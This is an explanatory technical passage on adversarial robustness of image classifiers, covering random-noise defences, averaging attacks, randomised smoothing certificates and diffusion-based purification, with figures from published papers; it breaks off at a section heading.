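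## Why would a defence add random noise to the input?

An attacker who knows a fixed filter can compute its output for any image before submitting it. If the system instead adds a fresh random number to every pixel value just before classifying an image, even an attacker with all the code and weights cannot know exactly which image the model will receive. A perturbation that relies on a small region of misclassified inputs may therefore fail.

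How much the noise helps depends on the shape of the region the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, the image is 0.1 from it, and an attacker has moved the image to 0.1 past it. The system adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel value. The noise moves the attacked image back to the correct side about 16% of the time, but it moves the unaltered image to the wrong side just as often, so the defender gains nothing overall.

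Random noise works better for the defender when the errors form a thin spike surrounded by correctly labelled points. Almost any random shift moves the attacked image out of the spike, and such shifts rarely move the unaltered image into it.

### How averaging answers the random draw

The attacker doesn't have to predict the noise, only to find a perturbation that works for most draws. The standard method, expectation over transformation, follows the average slope over several draws. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, write one step of the L-infinity version as

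x ← x + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(f(Tⱼ(x)), y) ).

Here T₁ to Tₘ are independent draws of the random transformation, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size. The attacker then clips the result to the ball. With m = 1 this is ordinary projected gradient descent, which uses one draw per step.

Suppose the slope for one pixel averages +1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw gives the correct sign only about 63% of the time. Averaging 30 draws reduces the standard deviation to 3/√30, or 0.55, and gives the correct sign about 97% of the time.

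Many small steps can have a similar effect without explicit averaging. If each step has a 63% chance of going the right way, 200 steps move the pixel a net 52 steps in the right direction, give or take about 14. An attacker with a fixed number of gradient calculations can therefore use them for more draws per step or for more steps.

Gao and colleagues used this to re-examine five defences that other researchers had broken with averaging. They turned the averaging off and, in most cases, changed the number or size of the steps.

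| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector that tests images with noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

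Strictly speaking, only cropping and resizing are random input transformations, and the discontinuous activation function isn't random at all, although the original attack on it relied on averaging. But the attacks without averaging succeeded almost every time, so these defences had too little randomness to stop even a standard attack. Gao and colleagues got the same result for a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. An attack with 50 gradient calculations always succeeded, whether it took 50 steps with one random rotation each or ten steps with five each.

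Averaging did help against stronger noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack aiming for a particular wrong label succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each. Noise this strong makes attacks harder, but it also causes an ordinary network to make many mistakes, so the defender has to retrain the network. Gao and colleagues argue that retraining undoes the protection.

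### Four stages of a noisy defence

A model f is invariant to a random transformation T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every draw of T and every input x. An attacker facing an invariant model can ignore T, because T never changes the answer. Training on noisy images teaches the model to give the same answer with and without noise, so it pushes the model towards invariance.

Their main example has inputs that are single numbers. Numbers with the label +1 follow a bell curve centred on 1, numbers with the label −1 follow one centred on −1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may move any number by up to 1. The defence goes through four stages:

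1. Without a defence, the best rule is to answer +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.
2. The defender adds noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 but leaves the threshold at 0. The noise shifts the numbers to the right as well as blurring them, so half of the −1 class is now on the wrong side.
3. Training on noisy data moves the threshold to 1, which corrects for the shift.
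4. The defender takes a majority vote over many draws. The remaining randomness cancels out, and the system gives the same answers as the original rule.

The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives the figures in the first two columns below. The last column follows from its formulas.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive an attack | All points correct under attack |
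|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Threshold retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the second column, which includes only points that the classifier got right before the attack. By that measure, noise raises robustness from 59.4% to 70.4%, training removes part of the gain, and voting removes the rest. They prove that, in this setting, robustness always falls as the defended classifier agrees more often with the undefended one.

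The last column includes every point, as robust accuracy usually does, and it never changes. The noise makes the system misclassify some points that the attacker would have succeeded on anyway, which improves the ratio without protecting any points. Whether the last column stays at exactly 50% depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.5, adding noise would lower it from 69% to 61%. With a budget of 1.5, adding noise would raise it from 31% to 39%, because the noise sometimes moves a successfully attacked point back across the threshold. A majority vote reverses the change in both cases.

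The example differs from image classification in two ways. Its inputs are single numbers, so the attacker only has to choose between left and right, and noise cannot make a carefully aimed perturbation miss. Its original rule is also already the best possible one, so training on noisy data cannot improve it. An ordinary image network, however, misclassifies some inputs very close to its data, and training on noise might move some of these errors further away.

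### Does retraining remove the protection on images?

Gao and colleagues tested the argument on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a random order. They used up to six of its 25 transformations. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the attacks' success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Their results for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 are less clear. The attack targeted one particular wrong label, with a budget of 8/255, 100 steps and 20 draws per step.

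| Noise (standard deviation) | Clean accuracy before and after retraining | Attack success before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

Attack success rose with retraining at every noise level, as expected from the invariance argument. However, the low rates before retraining mean little, because a network with 10.1% accuracy on ten classes does no better than guessing. Among the retrained networks, stronger noise was associated with much lower attack success, but also with much lower clean accuracy. Under the invariance argument, this remaining resistance would be due to imperfect training. It could also be due to a shift in the network's decision boundary from training on noisy images.

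Making the noise predictable helps separate these explanations. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used the same noise for every prediction instead of drawing it afresh. On CIFAR-10, a system that votes over five or more noisy copies of the input was about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise. A defence that adds noise and then refines the image with a learned model also performed almost identically with either. Fixing the noise reduced the robust accuracy of a diffusion-based purifier from 88% to 67%, but alternating between three noise patterns restored it to 88%. Most of the robustness in these tests therefore came from the voting or the clean-up rather than from the attacker's ignorance of the noise.

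Lucas and colleagues add that fresh noise can make a deployed system easier to beat. If the system labels an attacked image correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it does so N times in a row is pᴺ. When p is 99%, someone who submits the same image 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it mislabelled at least once. With fixed noise, resubmitting the image gives the same result every time. This matters when an attacker needs only one success and can easily make many attempts, as may be the case for someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter.

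### Where random noise can still hinder an attacker

Gao and colleagues make an exception for attackers who can only query the system. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a plain-language account of their work, they write that noise disrupts an attacker's search when queries are limited, but they found no evidence that random pre-processing works in the white-box setting. They also make an exception for randomised smoothing when it is used to certify a decision. Even with only query access, though, an attacker may be able to work out which transformation the system uses and average over it on their own computer.

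Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, tested noise as a defence against PopSkipJump, a label-only query attack designed for classifiers whose answers vary. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 raised robust accuracy by almost 13% but cut clean accuracy by almost 30%. The standard deviation had to stay below 0.02 to preserve clean accuracy, but robust accuracy above 70% required about 0.05.

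They improved this trade-off by adding noise only when the model's top score is below a threshold. Label-only attacks usually find the decision boundary by blending the original image with one from another class and repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. Near the boundary, the top two scores are nearly equal, so neither can be much above one half. Most genuine images get a higher top score, so they get no noise. This raised robust accuracy against PopSkipJump by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2%.

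The same rule would offer little protection against a white-box attacker, who can avoid the noise by searching for an image that the model labels wrongly with high confidence.

### Filaments and clumps

*A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters*, by Stalder and colleagues, makes a more hopeful case for noise. They measure the volume of points in the perturbation ball, which they call the adversarial sphere, that the model labels wrongly but a person would label correctly. They then hold this volume fixed and ask which arrangement of the errors would be worst for each defence.

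The worst case for a filter is the thin tube of errors described earlier, which runs from the edge of the ball towards the image. Suppose the ball has radius r and the filter multiplies changes by λ in the direction it shrinks most. An attack can then succeed even in that direction if the tube reaches inwards by at least r(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the tube has to reach halfway to the image. Stalder and colleagues assume a limit on how sharply the decision boundary can bend, so the tube can't be infinitely thin. A small volume of errors therefore allows only a short tube.

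Noise helps least when the errors form a round clump centred on the attacked image, because a random shift is then least likely to escape them. If the errors formed a thin tube instead, a random shift would almost certainly leave it. A filter handles a clump at the edge of the ball well, because it pulls the image inwards and out of the clump. To defeat both defences, the errors would have to form a thick region close to the original image, which requires more volume. Stalder and colleagues therefore expect noise and filtering to complement each other.

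The theory treats errors outside the ball as negligible, which doesn't fit the experiments well. The noise in the experiments has a variance of 0.032 per value, or a standard deviation of about 0.18. On a CIFAR-10 image, its L2 length is about 9.9, roughly twenty times the usual budget of 0.5. Nearly every noisy copy therefore lands far outside the ball, so the result depends on how the model labels images there. The geometry is a reason to try the combination, but it isn't enough to predict how much it will help.

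### What the combination achieves on its own

Stalder and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network. In both training and use, they added noise and then applied the bilateral filter ten times. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under three attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 (about eight levels) and an L2 budget of 0.51.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity attack | L-infinity attack with averaging | L2 attack |
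|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |

Under the L-infinity attack without averaging, the filter and the noise gained a total of 26.1 points when used separately, but 36.2 when used together. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains in four of the five attacks, all except the L2 attack. Filtering before adding noise worked less well, with 28.1% under the L-infinity attack without averaging and 15.1% with it.

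The averaging attack halved the accuracy of the combination to 18.9%, which probably still overestimates its robustness. The attack used only two random draws at each of its 50 steps, far fewer than the 30 used in earlier attacks on random cropping and resizing. The attack without averaging took only ten steps, so some of the difference between the two columns may come from the extra steps rather than the averaging.

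Applying the filter 50 times at test time raised accuracy to 47.3% against an attack that did not average over the randomness, and to 30.8% against one that did. A fast form of adversarial training reached 48.1% and 40.3% on the same type of network. The noise and filter therefore nearly matched adversarial training against the first attack but did worse against the second. They did much better against one L2 attack, with 56.6% compared with 20.9% for adversarial training.

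Combining noise with the filter gave no extra gain on Imagenet10, a ten-class set of larger photographs. With a budget of about 4/255, noise alone gave 38.2% and noise followed by the filter gave 37.9%. Stalder and colleagues suggest that each method already worked so well there that it left little room for improvement.

Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, had earlier combined a modified JPEG compression with training on noisy images. On ImageNet, with a budget of two levels, their classifier kept 42.23% accuracy under a many-step attack, compared with 43.46% for fast adversarial training. Their method adds noise only in training, so the noise could not have hidden anything from the attacker. The accuracy is therefore some evidence that training on noisy images can improve the network itself.

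### Adding noise and a filter to adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues also trained networks adversarially with the noise and filter in place. The table compares the robust accuracy of these networks at 8/255 with that of networks of the same design without this pre-processing. The appropriate test for a random defence is the AutoAttack variant that averages over random draws.

| Network | No pre-processing | Noise and filter | Noise and filter, averaging attack |
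|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| Medium | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| Medium, trained six times as long | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| Large | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| Earlier best model | 73.71% | – | – |

Stalder and colleagues present the large network's 74.32% as an advance on the previous record, which it beats by 0.6 points. But the earlier model contains no randomness, so averaging over draws would not weaken it. The fair comparison is between the new network's 73.00% and the earlier model's 73.71%, which puts the new network slightly behind. Its clean accuracy is also lower, at 90.12% compared with 93.68%. Its clearest advantage is efficiency, since it has about half as many parameters and needed about 35% of the computation for training.

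The benefit also shrinks as the networks improve. Under the averaging attack, noise and filtering added 6.5 points to the medium network with longer training but only 1.6 to the large one. The comparison for the large network is less exact, because other researchers trained the version without pre-processing and used three times as many synthetic images. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn similar transformations on their own, so that pre-processing mainly speeds up their training.

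Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gain may be gradient masking by the bilateral filter. The defended networks' advantage grew at larger budgets under standard attacks, but not under an attack designed for this defence. That attack ignores the noise, on the assumption that it averages to zero, and computes the gradient through the filter alone. At the standard budget, the defended networks still did better than the undefended ones by at least 5.5 points under every attack in that comparison. The researchers conclude that a substantial part of the improvement is real.

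However, their custom attack may be weaker than they suppose. A bilateral filter is not linear, so filtering a noise-free image does not give the average of many filtered noisy images. The filter is set to smooth colour differences of around 0.05 to 0.1, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.18. The filter will therefore treat much of the noise as edges and behave quite differently on the noisy images that the defended network receives. An attack with many more noise draws per step would be a better test.

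A small lead on RobustBench can disappear under a better attack. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the previous best model, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table, at 75.28%. An attack that used a smooth substitute for this operation reduced that accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same model without the operation. The model without it therefore remains the best adversarially trained model on the list. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, the corresponding figure is 42.66%, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

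*DIGN* (2026), short for "Divergent Gradient Response via Noise", reports higher accuracy for a newer defence that adapts already robust networks. Its comparisons include a reproduction of the noise-and-filter method. Under AutoAttack, it reports 76.11% on CIFAR-10 with a small network and 46.16% on CIFAR-100. A larger CIFAR-10 network reached 75.68%, with a clean accuracy of only 82.09%. For any defence that relies on noise, the result under an averaging attack matters more than the standard figure. Averaging lowered the accuracy of Stalder and colleagues' networks by between 1.3 and 4.9 points, and a loss of 2.4 points would bring *DIGN*'s best CIFAR-10 result level with the 73.71% of adversarial training alone.

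## Can input noise guarantee the answer throughout a ball?

A better attack could still lower any of the robust accuracies in the previous section. Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies mentioned earlier, instead uses noise to prove that no attack within a certain distance of the image can change the result. This distance grows with the winning class's share of the votes.

Earlier researchers had proved guarantees of this kind, but for smaller radii than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

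### From a vote to a radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each input value. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

g(x) = the label c that makes P(f(x + ε) = c) largest.

Suppose f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies, and no other label gets more than p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives label A to every point closer to x than

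R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into standard deviations above the mean. The other labels share at most 1 − p_A of the votes, so a simpler and more cautious formula is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a winning share of 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16 in L2 distance, which is more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

The simpler formula gives no radius when the winner has half the votes or fewer. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* points out that the full formula can still give one. If the winner has 45% and the runner-up 20%, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.18 at σ = 0.5.

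### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

When an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the example, 99% of the original cloud gets label A. We don't know where the other 1% lies, so the proof assumes it lies where the shift would reduce A's share the most.

Moving the cloud makes some points more likely and others less likely. The further a point lies in the direction of the move, the higher the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In the worst case, all the errors therefore lie as far as possible in that direction, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to it.

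For a flat boundary, the calculation is simple. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the original image, and after the move label A keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers A's share from 99% to about 91%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. Any other arrangement of the errors leaves A with at least as many votes, so A wins everywhere inside that radius.

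Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so only the length of δ matters, and the guaranteed region is a round ball. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any δ longer than the ball's radius, some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer, so certifying a larger region requires knowing more about f than its vote shares.

Gradient masking cannot inflate this radius, because the proof depends only on how often the base classifier outputs each label under noise, not on its gradients. The proof holds even if the base classifier is flat, jagged or random, and even if the attacker knows about the noise. Gao and colleagues object that a majority vote cancels the randomness, but this does not weaken the guarantee, which applies to the result of the vote.

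The theorem guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. In use, the system receives only the submitted image x′ and can certify a ball around it. If the ball's radius exceeds the attacker's budget, the original image lies inside the ball, so g gives it the same label.

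### The same formula for errors in noise

The same formula relates errors in noise to the distance to the nearest error for flat boundaries, as described earlier. Smoothing leaves a classifier with a flat boundary unchanged, and the certified radius equals the true distance to its nearest error. If the boundary is curved, f may have errors well inside the certified radius, but the smoothed classifier g cannot have any there.

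*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* tested how closely real networks follow the flat-boundary rule. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the rule's prediction for most images. An adversarially trained network departed from the rule most, with errors further away than its accuracy in noise implied.

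The rule is still unsafe for a single image. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle", so by the rule, the nearest image with that label should be 0.246 away. An attack found one at 0.189, but when it could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at only 0.024.

The paper also applies a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the error region. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, where μ is less than one half, then at least half of the copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of a misclassified input. The five networks tested were already close to this limit, so moving errors further from noisy images would require the networks to misclassify fewer noisy copies. Reducing mistakes in noise also enlarges the radius of a smoothed classifier.

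### How the number of copies caps the radius

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label. They use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula. Otherwise, the system abstains.

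Smaller samples give smaller certified radii. If 99% of the copies get the same label and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.99 with 1,000 and 1.15 with 100,000.

Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius, because the next copy might have got a different label. If α is the accepted risk and n the number of copies, the lower bound after a unanimous vote is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is

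R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, this gives the following limits.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Once the number of noisy copies, n, is large, using ten times as many increases the certified radius only slightly. To certify a much larger radius, the defender has to use stronger noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

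### Denoising before the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary one gives poor results because it was not trained on such noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead places a learned denoiser D in front of a pretrained classifier f, so each vote is f(D(x + ε)).

The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. An attacker may be able to fool it on particular copies, as happened to the learned denoisers described earlier, but the theorem still holds because the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier. The same denoiser without the vote would give no such guarantee.

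On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, Salman and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary network from 4% to 33%. They reached 31% without access to the network's internals, by training the denoiser with substitute networks. A network trained on noisy images reached 52%. The method needs only the classifier's labels, so they also used it to certify answers from four commercial image-recognition services.

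Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Such a model trains on images of the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where t sets the amount of noise. To match smoothing noise of strength σ, they choose t so that (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², multiply the noisy image by √α_t, and ask the model for its best estimate of the clean image.

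They run the model once for each copy, whereas generating an image normally takes many small steps. The usual process injects fresh noise at each step and tends to add sharp details absent from the original, so the classifier classifies the blurrier one-step images correctly more often. A more advanced sampler that injects no noise did better still. At σ = 0.5 it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

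The diffusion model was a better denoiser partly because it had trained on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate on images cleaned by a standard diffusion model and 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level.

The next table gives their ImageNet results with 10,000 copies per image. The classifier alone is 88.6% accurate on clean images.

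| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the cap. With 10,000 copies, the cap is 3.20σ, which is 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20 for these three noise levels. The zeros do not mean that an attacker would succeed on every image at those distances.

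### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Papers usually report the best result at each radius across several noise levels, so the 71.1% and 29.5% above come from different systems. Anyone deploying the defence has to choose one system.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) select the noise level separately for each image. The original proof would no longer apply if an attacker could change that selection. They proved that the guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball, and wrote the proof in Lean so that a computer can check it. One smoothed model selects the noise level by vote and certifies that choice, then another selects the label by vote. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their risks of error add up.

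Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improve the classifier instead. When noise σε is added to an image x, where ε has a standard deviation of 1, a denoiser that estimates ε as ε̂ returns x + σ(ε − ε̂). The remaining error can make the image unlike those the classifier was trained on. They search for noise that maximises the classifier's loss after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

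The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. Only the system by Sun and colleagues uses the same settings at every radius.

| Method | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

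Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five percentage points. In their comparison, the new training method certified six more images than ordinary fine-tuning at a radius of 0.5 and five more at 1.0.

On CIFAR-10, they certified 54.6% of 500 images at a radius of 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0. The 2022 method remains ahead at smaller radii, with 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5 after fine-tuning, compared with 69.6% and 62.8%. Part of that lead may come from its classifier, which was trained on a much larger image collection. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adjusts the denoising to each image and gains two percentage points over Carlini and colleagues in clean accuracy on ImageNet, but the lead narrows as the radius grows.

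Some papers, including Hedayatnia and colleagues', also report the average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" gets a unanimous vote on every cat picture, so its certified radius on those pictures keeps growing with the number of noisy copies, even though it is wrong about every other picture.

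### What a certified prediction costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each on a 2019-era graphics card. Dual smoothing, with 10,000 copies and a diffusion model, takes 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on newer hardware, compared with 14.07 seconds for the same pipeline with a single noise level.

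Returning only a label takes much less computation. With 100 copies, the ImageNet system of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit the abstention rule by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote is nearly tied. The system will often abstain there, although the attacker cannot make it return a wrong label.

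Recent work tries to make certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the model, and reports certification almost ten times faster with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. The theorem needs a valid lower bound on p_A, so the full guarantee may not hold if the approximation sets that bound too high. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) measured about three minutes per ImageNet image for standard smoothing, and its own method was 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion pipelines.

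*LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for critical security uses, and that lowering the risk requires far more copies. The risk is real, but the increase in copies seems fairly modest. By the formula for the cap, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same largest radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy changed little with α.

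The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid. In the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, the system that can certify a radius of 3.0 gets 60.0% of clean images right, almost 29 points less than the classifier alone. More noise does not always give a larger certified radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that a class occupying a bounded or narrow region loses votes as the noise grows, until the smoothed classifier no longer predicts it. For a class that fills a ball of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ above about 0.18 is typically longer than 10, so most noisy copies of even the central image fall outside the class.

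### Round balls, cubes and high dimensions

A certificate for a round ball covers only a small cube inside it. If each of d input values can change by up to ε, the possible inputs form a cube whose corners are ε√d from its centre. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 1.16 from the worked example therefore guarantees the answer for changes of up to 1.16/√3,072, or about 0.021, per value. This is just over 5/255, while the usual budget is 8/255.

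The certified radius must reach 1.74 to cover the full 8/255 cube, which at σ = 0.5 requires the winning label to get about 99.975% of the votes. The fine-tuned system of Sun and colleagues certifies a radius of 1.75 for only 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images, while the highest AutoAttack accuracy for the cube on RobustBench is 75.28%. But a certificate gives only a lower bound on robustness, so the smoothed system may be much more robust in the cube than the certificate shows.

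For larger images, the same radius guarantees the answer against smaller changes per value. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 3.0 covers changes of only about two levels per value. Covering the 4/255 cube that RobustBench uses for ImageNet would take a radius of about 6.1.

A different kind of noise does not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proved that, for noise drawn independently for each value, the largest certifiable radius in Lp distance shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For L-infinity, this is 1/√d, the same rate as converting an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius. Gaussian noise therefore scales with dimension about as well as any independent noise.

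Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extended the result to every noise distribution that guarantees robustness for all base classifiers. They showed that, for an L-infinity radius of ε, the typical size of the noise on 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to ε√d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in a large enough image the noise hides the content.

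The evidence is less discouraging for L2 distance. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the certified L2 radius that also contains a factor of 1/√d. That factor multiplies the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the two roughly cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. Cohen and colleagues add that larger images can tolerate more noise per pixel, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. An object obscured by noise of σ = 0.5 at 56 by 56 pixels may still be recognisable at 224 by 224 with the same noise, so the defender can raise σ for the larger image and certify a larger L2 radius.

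## Do generative models clean perturbed inputs more reliably?

The certified systems run a diffusion model on thousands of noisy copies of an image to certify the classifier's vote. Purification uses the same kind of model to clean the image once, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It provides no proof, but it takes far less computation and doesn't require retraining the classifier or making assumptions about the attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure.

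### How much noise is enough?

Like the smoothing systems, DiffPure first multiplies the submitted image by √α and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − α). The defender adds more noise by lowering α from 1 towards 0. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one, until it produces a complete new image. The classifier receives only this new image.

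The noise must be strong enough to hide the attacker's changes, or the model may redraw them along with everything else. But if it is so strong that only rough shapes and colours survive, the model may turn a cat into a plausible small dog.

Nie and colleagues proved a theorem about each danger. In the first, they showed that the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between clean and adversarial images never grows as the defender adds noise. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this does not guarantee that the redrawn image belongs to the original class. The second theorem limits the distance between the purified image and the clean original to the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This limit is lowest with no noise, when the purifier returns the attacker's image. The theorem therefore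 explains why a defender should limit the noise, but not why purification should bring an image closer to the original.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to hide a perturbation with noise. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe a common schedule with 1,000 noising steps. After 100 steps, 1 − α is about 0.10, so the noise on each value has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes a budget of 8/255 equal to 0.063. The noise on each value is therefore about five times as large as the attacker's change. But if the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, the whole perturbation has a length of about 3.3, even after the noising process scales the image by √α. The noise along the perturbation's direction is typically only 0.32. The noise therefore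 hides the change to each pixel but not the overall pattern, and the defence depends on the diffusion model treating that pattern as noise.

Lee and Kim varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy at first rose.

### The first claims and the first re-test

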